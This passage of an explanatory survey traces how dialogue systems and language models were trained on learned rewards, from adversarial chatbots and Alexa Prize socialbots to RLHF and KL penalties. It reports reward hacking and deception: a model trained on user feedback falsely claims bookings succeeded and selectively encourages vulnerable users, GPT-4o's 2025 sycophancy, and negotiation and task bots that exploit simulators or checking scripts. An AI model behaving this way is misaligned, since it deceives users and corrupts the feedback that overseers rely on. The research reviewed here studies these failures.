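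These differences are also small compared with the classifier's errors. Li and colleagues tested it on cases with a known expected accuracy, such as human dialogues labelled as machine ones, where it should be right half the time. Its accuracy was off by 0.19 on average, about four times the gap between the first and last rows of the table. This bias may affect every system equally, in which case the ranking still holds.

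The human judgements are stronger. Judges compared 200 of the adversarial system's replies with those of the mutual-information system, and preferred the adversarial system's reply in 62% of cases and the other in 18%. For three-turn conversations between two copies of the same system, the figures were 72% and 10%. The hand-written reward of 2016 had done as well on conversations but had hardly improved single replies. Again, the judges read the conversations and did not take part in them.

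The gain did not carry over to machine translation in early experiments. Li and colleagues suspect that the method helps most when many different replies are acceptable, because ordinary training then leaves a large gap between the model's replies and human ones.

### Whole dialogues about restaurants

Liu and Lane used a discriminator to score each of a restaurant system's dialogues once, at the end. The system first learned to copy 1,612 training dialogues from DSTC2, a public collection of restaurant searches. The discriminator first learned from 500 successful dialogues and 500 random ones, then kept training while the system practised with a simulated user learned from the DSTC2 recordings.

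After 6,000 practice dialogues, training with the inferred reward had improved the success rate by 7.4% over the copied policy. A hand-written reward, which gave a point for each slot the system got right and each request it answered, improved it by 4.2%. A reward based on the true outcome did much better than the hand-written one, but the true outcome is not available in a real service.

The discriminator was fairly inaccurate. Before practice began, the best version classified 70.6% of simulated test dialogues correctly. It also needed labelled dialogues, since a person or program had to identify the successful ones. With 100 labelled dialogues, the discriminator's scores were useless for training, and 250 brought no clear improvement. The results were also less stable than with a fixed reward because the reward kept changing during training.

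Liu and Lane identified another problem, caused by treating resemblance to successful dialogues as quality. As the system improves, it may find a good way to run a dialogue that none of the successful examples used. The discriminator gives it a low score because it is unfamiliar, and training then discourages it. To address this, they let users occasionally report that a conversation had gone well, and added those conversations to the successful examples. The success rate rose further when positive feedback was available 10% or 20% of the time.

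### Collapse, and the limits of sounding human

A generator can also collapse, which means that it gives the same few replies to almost any message. Training pushes it towards whatever currently fools the discriminator, and a score for each reply on its own does not penalise sameness. Retraining the discriminator works against this. If it sees equal numbers of human and machine replies and learns perfectly, its score for a reply y is

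$$D(y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y) + p_{\text{machine}}(y)}$$

If people answer "How old are you?" with "I don't know" 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, but the generator always does, the score is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%. A discriminator that learned from an earlier, more varied generator would still give the reply a score of around 50%. The score drops only after the discriminator is retrained, and by then the generator may have switched to another stock reply. To keep replies varied in all their systems, Li and colleagues also removed very short replies from the training data, gave dull ones less weight and penalised repeated words.

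If training succeeds completely, the discriminator gives every reply a 50% chance of being human, and the generator produces each reply exactly as often as people do. These replies include evasions, mistakes and insults, as well as claims that are false when a machine makes them. When a film character asked how long the listener had suffered from "falling sickness", the adversarial system answered, "A few months, I guess", while the ordinary model replied that it was not a doctor. The adversarial system's reply is more human, so the discriminator has no basis for penalizing its false claim.

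This problem affects task-oriented systems less because their designers can choose which conversations the systems imitate. Liu and Lane used successful dialogues as positive examples, and MultiWOZ contains conversations with people who were trying to help.

### Retraining the judge for language models

In RLHF, developers usually freeze the reward model while they train the language model, so replies that exploit the reward model's errors keep getting high scores. A discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest replies, so once a trick becomes common, the discriminator learns to classify it as machine writing and stops scoring it highly. This requires no new human judgements, whereas updating a reward model in RLHF requires annotators to compare the new replies.

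A frozen reward model, however, gives the policy a fixed target, and annotators can prefer an answer that is better than anything in the human examples. A discriminator penalizes any difference from the examples, even an improvement. Retraining the discriminator also causes the instability that Liu and Lane saw, and a trick that has stopped working may return once the discriminator has been retrained to detect others.

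Language models make it possible to choose better examples. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to imitate a stronger one using only the stronger model's text, not its internal probabilities. The small model is the generator, and a discriminator learns to tell its answers from the stronger model's. The discriminator's score is the generator's reward, and both models keep training together, as in the 2017 chatbot. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way came close to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a benchmark of real users' requests.

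The examples here are answers from an assistant already trained to be helpful, so resemblance to them is a much better measure of usefulness than resemblance to film dialogue was. But the reward still measures only resemblance, so if the teacher flatters users or confidently states a falsehood, the student gets a higher reward for doing the same.

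## Training on user ratings: the Alexa Prize socialbots and after

The Alexa Prize, a competition Amazon announced in 2016, let researchers evaluate a chatbot by the opinions of people who had just talked to it. This was a more direct measure than adversarial training's, which scored a chatbot by its resemblance to people talking with each other. University teams built "socialbots" that chatted with users of Amazon's Alexa voice assistant about subjects such as films, sport and politics. The long-term goal, according to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020), was a socialbot that could hold a coherent, engaging conversation for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5.

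*Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes the first year of the Alexa Prize. When a user said "Alexa, let's chat", Alexa connected them to a random socialbot without telling them which one. Users could stop at any time, and Alexa then asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again. Nobody paid them or gave them a task. Fifteen socialbots went live in May 2017, and by November people had talked to them for more than 40,000 hours. The Cambridge restaurant guide, by comparison, had learned from 2,960 paid calls.

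### What a rating measures

Ratings were optional. *Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) covers a month of conversations with the socialbot that won in 2017. Users rated 43% of the 160,210 conversations that lasted at least three turns. Of those ratings, 40% were 5s and 23% were 1s or 2s. People who left without rating had probably liked the conversation less (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*), so the average ratings leave out many of the worst experiences.

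Users also give a single rating to a whole conversation, and conversations with Sounding Board averaged 19.4 turns. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) notes that one conversation can contain both good and bad stretches.

User ratings are unreliable even as a verdict on the whole conversation. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the 2018 winner. Users gave 44% of them a 5, but an expert who reread 50 of those conversations rated 27 of them 4 or lower. Two researchers also compared about 400 pairs of conversations and picked the better one in each. The users' ratings disagreed with the researchers' choice in about a third of the pairs. Among pairs whose ratings were one point apart, the disagreement rate was 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

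Much of the variation in user ratings has nothing to do with the replies. Serban and colleagues list the user's mood, age and expectations among the influences on ratings, along with speech recognition errors and a single misunderstanding near the end of the conversation. Fang and colleagues found that extraverted users gave higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.20 after accounting for the number of turns.

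Averages over many users are much more trustworthy than individual ratings. Amazon employees also rated the 15 socialbots, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the public's. But small improvements are hard to detect. Sounding Board's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.40, so a difference of 0.1 points between two versions becomes statistically significant only after about 1,500 ratings of each. Predicting individual ratings is harder still. A model that Amazon trained on 60,000 rated conversations had a typical error of 1.3 points on the five-point scale.

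### The Montreal socialbot

The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms entered the first competition with MILABOT, which Serban and colleagues designed to use as few handwritten rules as possible. It had 22 response models, including templates, a question-answering service, and neural networks that wrote replies or retrieved them from sources such as Reddit. At each turn these models proposed replies. If one of these was a priority reply, such as the answer to "What is your name?", the system used it; otherwise, a learned policy chose among them.

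Every version of the policy started from the same reply scorer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave 199,678 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well candidate replies suited the conversation, and a neural network learned to predict these ratings from 1,458 features. Workers tended to overrate generic replies, which are acceptable once but tedious when repeated, so the researchers lowered some of the ratings by rule. About 46% of the replies the scorer chose were still ones that workers had rated poor or very poor.

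A good reply does not guarantee a good conversation, so the researchers also used 4,340 rated conversations to train a reward model that predicted the user's final rating from 23 features of the conversation and the reply. Always guessing the average rating gave a mean squared error of 0.99, and the reward model lowered it by only about 3%, to 0.96. By comparison, Walker's formula had explained 39% of the variation for ELVIS, whose callers answered a full survey.

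Another version used REINFORCE on recorded conversations. An older policy had held those conversations, so each update includes the usual off-policy correction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;r_t$$

Here h_t is the conversation so far and a_t is the reply the old policy chose. The exact correction multiplies the ratios for every turn up to t. If each ratio were 2, the product would reach 1,024 after ten turns, and a few conversations would dominate training. The researchers kept only the current turn's ratio, which is less accurate but varies much less.

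The reward r_t is the user's rating divided by the number of turns, or 0 if the user's next message was negative. A 20-turn conversation rated 4 thus gives each reply a reward of either 0.2 or 0. Because rewards are never negative and the update has no baseline, even a conversation rated 1 makes most of its replies slightly more likely. The policy can improve only because better-rated conversations have a larger effect.

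The researchers trained the last version with Q-learning in a simulation. Simulating what a person would say next about any subject is about as hard as building the chatbot, so they simulated much less.

1. The simulation starts in one of 60 abstract states. A state records the type of the user's last message (one of ten, such as a request or a greeting), whether its tone was negative, neutral or positive, and whether it contained only very common words.
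2. The program draws a recorded conversation at random whose last message fits that state.
3. The policy picks one of the candidate replies, and the reply scorer gives it a reward between −2 and 2.
4. Neural networks trained on about 500,000 recorded turns predict the next abstract state, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Every message the policy received was real, but the next message could come from a conversation about something else, so the policy could not learn to develop a subject over several turns. The discount factor was also at most 0.5, so a reward three turns ahead counted for an eighth or less of its full value. In the simulation, the trained policy did no better than the scorer it had started from.

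### Three live tests

In three tests in the summer of 2017, the researchers assigned Alexa users to policies at random and counted only each user's first rating. The baseline used the question-answering service when that service had an answer, and templates otherwise. The table gives average ratings with 95% margins of error.

| Policy | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no learning | 2.86 ± 0.22 | – | – |
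| Reply scorer | 2.80 ± 0.21 | – | – |
| Reply scorer, tuned to the reward model | 2.74 ± 0.21 | – | – |
| REINFORCE on users' ratings | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
| REINFORCE on the reward model | 2.84 ± 0.23 | – | – |
| Q-learning in simulation | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |
| Users per policy, approximately | 200 | 600 | 300 |

In the first test, Q-learning beat all the other policies at the 95% level on a one-tailed test, which checks only for an improvement. REINFORCE was ahead in the second test, and the two were almost equal in the third. In an average of the three differences that gives more weight to the more precise ones, REINFORCE led by 0.01 points, with a margin of error of 0.13.

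Serban and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE and Q-learning both improved substantially on the other policies. For REINFORCE, this relies on comparing scores from different weeks, which they say elsewhere is unsafe because the users changed. For example, fewer children were on holiday by the second test, and more users had tried rival socialbots. The baseline ran only in the first test, where REINFORCE tied with it and Q-learning scored 0.29 higher, with a margin of error of 0.30. Q-learning's borderline lead is therefore the only evidence that learning beat a simple rule. Neither policy that used the reward model beat the baseline, which is unsurprising given how poorly the model predicted ratings.

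The researchers' estimates before the tests were also misleading. They had applied the same correction to recorded conversations and predicted ratings of 2.45 for REINFORCE, 2.08 for Q-learning and 2.06 for the reply scorer. They had warned that this method favoured REINFORCE, which was trained to maximise the same estimate.

Of the two leading policies, REINFORCE more often chose the templates' safe, generic replies, while Q-learning chose more facts, newspaper comments and search results. Serban and colleagues suggest that children forgave the riskier replies more readily than adults, which would explain the reversal, but the researchers did not know who was speaking.

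### What the leading socialbots relied on

The three finalists had an average user rating of 3.31 during the semi-finals, higher than any Montreal policy in any test. The most successful entries relied mainly on conversations that people had planned in advance.

Sounding Board had a main program that managed the conversation and smaller ones for particular kinds of exchange, such as sharing a fact or discussing a film. These programs followed designed rules and drew on a collection of content that the system updated daily. A panel of judges gave it 3.17 after conversations averaging 10 minutes 22 seconds. *Gunrock* (Yu, Cohn and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar structure, with handwritten templates and more than 1,000 prepared answers to questions about the socialbot itself. Machine learning helped Gunrock interpret what users said, but rules determined where the conversation went next.

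Emory University's entry, Emora, also used a designed network of states. Finch, Finch and colleagues (2020) say in *Emora* that handcrafted templates were the most reliable way to produce natural-sounding replies. Users gave the socialbot an average rating of 3.61 in the last week of the semi-finals. Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal used neural networks to write some replies within handwritten conversations. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) reports that it came second of nine in the fourth competition, with an average rating of 3.58. An earlier paper on the same socialbot, also called *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), warns that neural replies become worse and less consistent as a conversation goes on.

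Alana, a finalist in 2017, used a learned ranker to choose among the replies of several smaller bots. Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues trained the ranker on user feedback (*An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue*, 2017). Ram and colleagues found that teams with a strong method for choosing replies improved their ratings significantly. But designing the user's experience took the least effort and brought the largest gains, they found, and teams that neglected it for the sake of science were not among the top performers.

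Conversation length correlated only weakly (0.14) with users' ratings of Sounding Board. Fang and colleagues compared conversations of similar length that users had rated 5 with ones rated 1 or 2. Users engaged with 62.5% of the topics in the first group and 28.6% in the second. Users engaged with about four topics per conversation in both groups, so the low-rated conversations must have had many more topics that users did not engage with. Serban and colleagues found that conversations in which MILABOT asked an opening question about animals, food or films received an average rating of 3.17 with its two best policies, compared with 2.91 for news and politics.

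Users rated Gunrock higher when they spoke at greater length, asked about its backstory or told it about a pet. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that talkative people and pet owners may simply give higher ratings. If so, training a policy to ask everyone about pets would not raise its ratings.

### Thumbs-up in the training of ChatGPT

Companies that run large language models receive similar feedback in much larger amounts through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

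OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, and that the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including ones to memory, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' feedback scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If users' feedback has 30% of the weight, the combined scores are 0.76 for the honest answer and 0.69 for the flattering one. At 40%, they are 0.68 and 0.72, so training begins to favour the flattering answer.

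Before OpenAI released the update, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a weak check because it partly measured approval, which the new signal had trained the model to win. Testing a dialogue policy on the simulator that trained it has a similar flaw. OpenAI's first statement blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, reproduces part of the statement.

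OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the thumbs-up signal from the other changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied such a signal on its own in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had other language models play the users and judge its replies. They then used KTO, the algorithm that needs only a good-or-bad label, to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process with the updated model.

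In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor feedback when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The Cambridge callers had likewise approved of incomplete calls when the system sounded competent. In another task, users described a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. Such behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

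The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second task susceptible, and had the rest approve of sound advice. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users and give the others sound advice. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. Encouraging everybody then lowers the average rating by 0.96, while encouraging only the 2% raises it by 0.02, so encouragement improves ratings only if the model can tell users apart. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply.

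Two remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the second task, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The other remedy used a language model to discard harmful conversations before training, much as the Cambridge researchers had discarded calls where the rating and the task check disagreed. This stopped the false claims of success in the booking task, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter often missed.

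Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. Their results show what training on approval can produce if some real users do the same, but not how many do. Averaging reactions over many users, as *IEvoAgent* does, should make targeting a small group less rewarding.

### Choosing among prepared replies

The worst behavior Serban and colleagues describe in a MILABOT policy is a preference for bland replies. The policy could only choose among candidates generated by its response models, so it could not compose a flattering or false reply to suit a particular user. A language model writes its own replies, and training can make any of them more likely. The MILABOT policy also learned from only a few thousand noisy ratings, and the researchers retrained just a small part of the network on them to avoid overfitting.

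Developers also kept the riskiest subjects away from learned components. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that Alana's rule-based bots had to handle requests for medical, financial and legal advice. Amazon took socialbots offline if they produced offensive replies, until their teams fixed the problem.

Prepared replies could still be untrue. In one conversation, Gunrock claimed to have recently watched *Crazy Rich Asians* and to remember watching *A Star Is Born*. Its designers wanted it to have a consistent personality and had prepared the content behind these claims, so they could read through it and correct it. Llama's false booking confirmations, however, came from training and appeared only in conversations where the tool had failed.

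## Keeping a learned policy close to human language

Llama's false booking confirmations were in good English, but reinforcement learning can damage the language too. If the reward depends only on how the conversation ends, a garbled message gets the same reward as a grammatical one that leads to the same result. Small changes in wording then build up, and the reward does nothing to reverse them, a problem researchers call language drift.

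### The negotiating chatbots

The best-known case is *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain. Two players divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each has private values for the objects, which add up to 10 points. They chat, and then each enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, or there is no deal, both score 0.

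The researchers collected 5,808 of these dialogues from paid workers and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network was fluent but compromised too readily. It was then trained with REINFORCE against a copy of itself, with the points it scored as the reward. When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers froze one copy. They also made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

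That summer, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two bots after they invented their own language, but the paper describes a routine training problem and its fix. The researchers wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people, so the bots had to keep using English.

The table gives average scores, with the opponent's score in brackets. The last chatbot also simulated the rest of the dialogue several times for each of ten possible messages and sent the message with the best average result.

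| Chatbot | Against the imitator | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 (5.5) | 4.7 (5.8) | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 (4.2) | 4.3 (5.0) | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and look-ahead | 8.3 (4.2) | 4.6 (4.2) | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning greatly raised the chatbot's score against the imitator, the simulated user it trained with, but its average score against people fell. The policy had learned to exploit the imitator. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words, and the imitator gave in, while people often left with nothing.

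The look-ahead chatbot also drifted in a subtler way. It sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. Each sentence was correct English, but "Deal" no longer meant that the chatbot had accepted the offer.

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) repeated the negotiation training with the same four-to-one mix, but the supervised updates did not keep the chatbot's language from deteriorating. Its reward rose from 3.75 to 7.61, while the number of different messages it used across all the test scenarios fell from 109 to five. It had learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in.

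Zhao and colleagues also trained a system on MultiWOZ with no supervised updates. The system wrote a reply at each turn of a recorded conversation, and a script checked whether the replies contained the information the user had asked for. Success rose from 61.0% to 79.1%, while BLEU, which measures overlap with the recorded replies, fell from 18.9 to 1.4. The system had learned to pass this check by filling its replies with train numbers, places and days. With one supervised update for every 100 reinforcement learning updates, the language improved but success rose less.

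### Measuring drift between two programs

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no correct wording to compare each message with. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game in which each message can be compared with a known English translation. One program reads a French sentence and sends an English message to a second program, which translates the message into German. Both programs had already learned to translate. The first program's reward is the probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence, so the reward does not require the message to be in English. The sentences are picture captions available in all three languages, so the researchers could score the English and the German separately.

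| Training | BLEU, English message | BLEU, German result |
|---|---|---|
| None in the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second program learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Same, with a reward for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When both programs learned freely, the German improved but the English got much worse. One message ended with the word "table" repeated six times. In another run, the programs used "punk" to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 messages where the correct English had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. The German was still correct because the second program had learned the new meaning too.

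Adding the message's probability under a separate English language model to the reward restored much of the English, but that model would also give a high probability to a fluent sentence about something else. The picture reward, which comes from a model that matches captions to images, makes the message describe the right scene. Both additions also improved the German, so the programs did not need the drift to do the task well.

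### Staying close to the recordings

Designers of telephone systems had a similar problem with dialogue acts. *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets* (Henderson, Lemon and Georgila, 2008) develops a method, first published in 2005, for learning from recordings alone, with no simulated user in training. The data were 1,683 flight-booking dialogues between people and eight existing systems. The state included every feature that might matter, so there were more than 10^386 possible states, and the policy chose among 74 actions. In 61% of the recorded system turns, the state appeared nowhere else in the data.

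With so little data per state, Q-learning needs a formula to estimate the value of actions nobody tried there. Some of these estimates will be far too high, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to choose the overrated ones. In the worst case, it ends the call after the greeting because the formula overestimates the value of doing so. A policy that can explore tries the action, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate, but one that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't test its estimates this way.

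Henderson and colleagues therefore trained two models. A supervised model estimated how much data there was for each action in a given state, and a reinforcement learning model estimated the action's value. The combined policy avoided actions with too little data and used the value estimates to choose among the others. It did better than either model alone when tested with simulated users fitted to a different part of the recordings, and scored 10% higher than the average of the original systems. The policy that Lemon and colleagues tested on 18 people came from the same flight recordings and was adapted to tourist information.

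### Learning the plan and freezing the wording

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy that separates choosing an act from wording it, as older systems did, but within a neural network. The network first picks a code of ten variables with 20 possible values each, and a decoder then turns the code into a sentence. Both parts learn from human dialogues, without labels for what the codes mean. Reinforcement learning then changes only how the network picks the code, so the decoder keeps writing like the people in those dialogues. Each turn is also one decision instead of dozens, so it is easier to tell which decision led to the reward.

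In the negotiation, the code-based system scored almost as high as the one that learned word by word (7.27 against 7.61) and used 202 different messages instead of five. On MultiWOZ, both had a success rate of 79%, but BLEU was 12.8 for the code-based system and 1.4 for the other. The code-based system's BLEU had been 19.1 before reinforcement learning, so a frozen decoder reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. The policy can still choose codes that were rare in the human data, and the decoder was trained on few examples of those. All these results come from simulated partners and recorded dialogues.

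### KL control

A large pretrained language model offers another way to stay close to human language, because it gives a probability p(a | s) for every possible next word a in a conversation s. KL control subtracts from the reward a measure of how far the policy π has moved from those probabilities:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \frac{r_t}{c}\Big] - D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \log p(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

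The constant c sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. Putting the second formula into the first shows that each word in effect earns

$$\frac{r_t}{c} + \log p(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The log p term penalizes words that have low probability under the pretrained model. The −log π term, which GDPL also used, rewards the policy for spreading probability over several options.

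The best policy follows from this in three steps. Let V(s) be the highest total the policy can expect from s onwards, and let Ψ(s, a) be the value of choosing word a, leaving out the −log π term for that word:

$$\Psi(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a\mid s) + \gamma V(s')$$

In each state the policy should maximise the average of Ψ(s, a) − log π(a | s). Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, makes π(a | s) proportional to e^Ψ(s, a). Putting that policy back into the average gives V(s) = log Σ e^Ψ(s, a), and so

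$$\Psi^*(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a\mid s) + \gamma \log\sum_{a'} e^{\Psi^*(s',a')}$$

This is the Bellman equation with a soft maximum in place of the ordinary one. The soft maximum uses every estimate, which reduces overestimation.

If the policy chooses a whole reply y at once, the best policy has a simpler form, with π(y) proportional to p(y)e^(r(y)/c). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring reply.

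Suppose, for example, that a nonsense reply has a probability of 10^−12 under the pretrained model and a reward of 5. A fluent, gushing reply has a probability of 1% and a reward of 3, and all other replies earn 0. A policy that only maximises reward will always produce the nonsense. With the penalty and c = 1, the nonsense remains extremely rare and the probability of the gushing reply rises to 17%. With c = 0.5, it reaches 80%. The nonsense becomes more likely than the gushing reply only when c drops below about 0.09.

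### Tests on people

Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to chit-chat in 2019. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. They trained new chatbots on this fixed batch so that they could check a policy before releasing it to users. They computed the reward from users' reactions instead of asking for ratings, using positive emotion, laughter (measured by counting "ha"s), words typed and conversation length. They added points when the chatbot matched the user's meaning or asked questions.

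Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 46,061 pairs in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020). In both studies, paid workers talked to the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, for a total between 5 and 35. Each study used different raters, so the columns are not comparable.

| Chatbot | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | – | 16.0 |
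| Q-learning | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| Q-learning with cautious value estimates | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| Q-learning limited to words sampled from the pretrained model | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| KL control, ordinary maximum | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| KL control, soft maximum | 14.7 | 11.3 |

Without the penalty, the Q-learning chatbot earned reward in the easiest ways, by asking a question in every turn and making every reply as long as the program allowed. It produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Sampling words from the pretrained model did not help much, because the chatbot then chose among those words using value estimates that had also drifted. The chatbots trained with KL control became polite and cheerful, and wrote plausible English.

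In 2020, however, people gave the pretrained model a higher total than any of the chatbots trained with reinforcement learning. KL control did elicit more laughter and positive emotion, which the reward measured. But the trained chatbots repeated themselves more, and Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards did not cover everything that makes a good conversation. In a separate comparison of single rewards, a penalty for repetition scored best, at 15.5. The KL penalty kept the language usable but could not make up for a poor reward.

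### From chatbots to language models

Several parts of RLHF resemble earlier dialogue research without descending from it. The KL penalty does descend from it, at least in part. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, state that they use a KL constraint following Jaques and colleagues' work of 2017 and 2019. The 2017 work fine-tuned sequence generators, with rewards based on music theory, and the 2019 work is the chit-chat study. Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, combined the constraint with a reward model fitted to people's choices, which they took from Christiano and colleagues, and trained GPT-2 with PPO on

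$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here ρ is the pretrained model, and β serves the same purpose as c. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* cites Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) among the RLHF work that made this objective popular.

Jaques and colleagues (2020) cite Henderson and colleagues' method as earlier work that kept a conversation close to its training data, but their own penalty comes from control theory. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, lists both methods as examples of learning dialogue from fixed data.

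The formula for the best policy later made it possible to drop the separate reward model. Rearranging it gives a reply's reward as β log(π/ρ) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the constant cancels when comparing two replies to the same prompt. As *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* explains, direct preference optimization uses this to fit the language model directly to people's choices.

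### What the penalty lets through

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue stories cheerfully, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward. The model continued very different openings with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this 99.97% likely to be positive. A bonus for varied output, which did not keep the model close to the pretrained one, produced different gibberish.

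The penalty kept the text fluent, but the text could still be bad. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. People had given sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent.

A summarizing model trained on 60,000 human judgements learned a less obvious shortcut, which was to copy whole sentences. It did this 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. People preferred its summaries to those written by humans for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the judges were mainly checking for accuracy, which is quick when the sentences are copied. The penalty did little to discourage copying because the copied sentences were ordinary English. Such a penalty also does little to discourage flattery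 of the kind that appeared in GPT-4o in 2025, because people flatter each other in much of the text that language models learn from.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a policy is trained too far against an imperfect reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against smaller reward models fitted to its labels. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty, which discourages this movement, raised the small models' scores at a given distance but did not measurably improve the large model's. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, which limits the harm from a flawed reward but does not correct it.

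The penalty can also hold back useful changes, since it treats every departure from the pretrained model alike. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes weighting the penalty by how certain the pretrained model was at each word, so that the policy can explore where that model was unsure. On addition problems, the weighted penalty beat the standard one. The weighting does not help when the pretrained model is confident and wrong, because the penalty is then strongest and pulls the policy back towards the mistake.

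## Why most products kept hand-written dialogue flows

Most companies that sold telephone systems in the 2000s had designers write every prompt and every condition for playing it, even as researchers developed learned policies. This took a lot of labour, but it was a simpler way to keep the systems from saying anything strange. Williams wrote in a 2010 case study that a large commercial design might fill 100 pages of flowcharts and cover about 1,000 dialogue situations, and that no designer could keep ten times as many in mind. A learned policy could distinguish far more situations, and Williams thought that automating even a few percent more calls would be commercially valuable.

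### What the client was buying

*Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (Paek and Pieraccini, 2008) explained the industry's position to researchers. Tim Paek worked at Microsoft Research, and Roberto Pieraccini had helped devise the first learned policies at AT&T.

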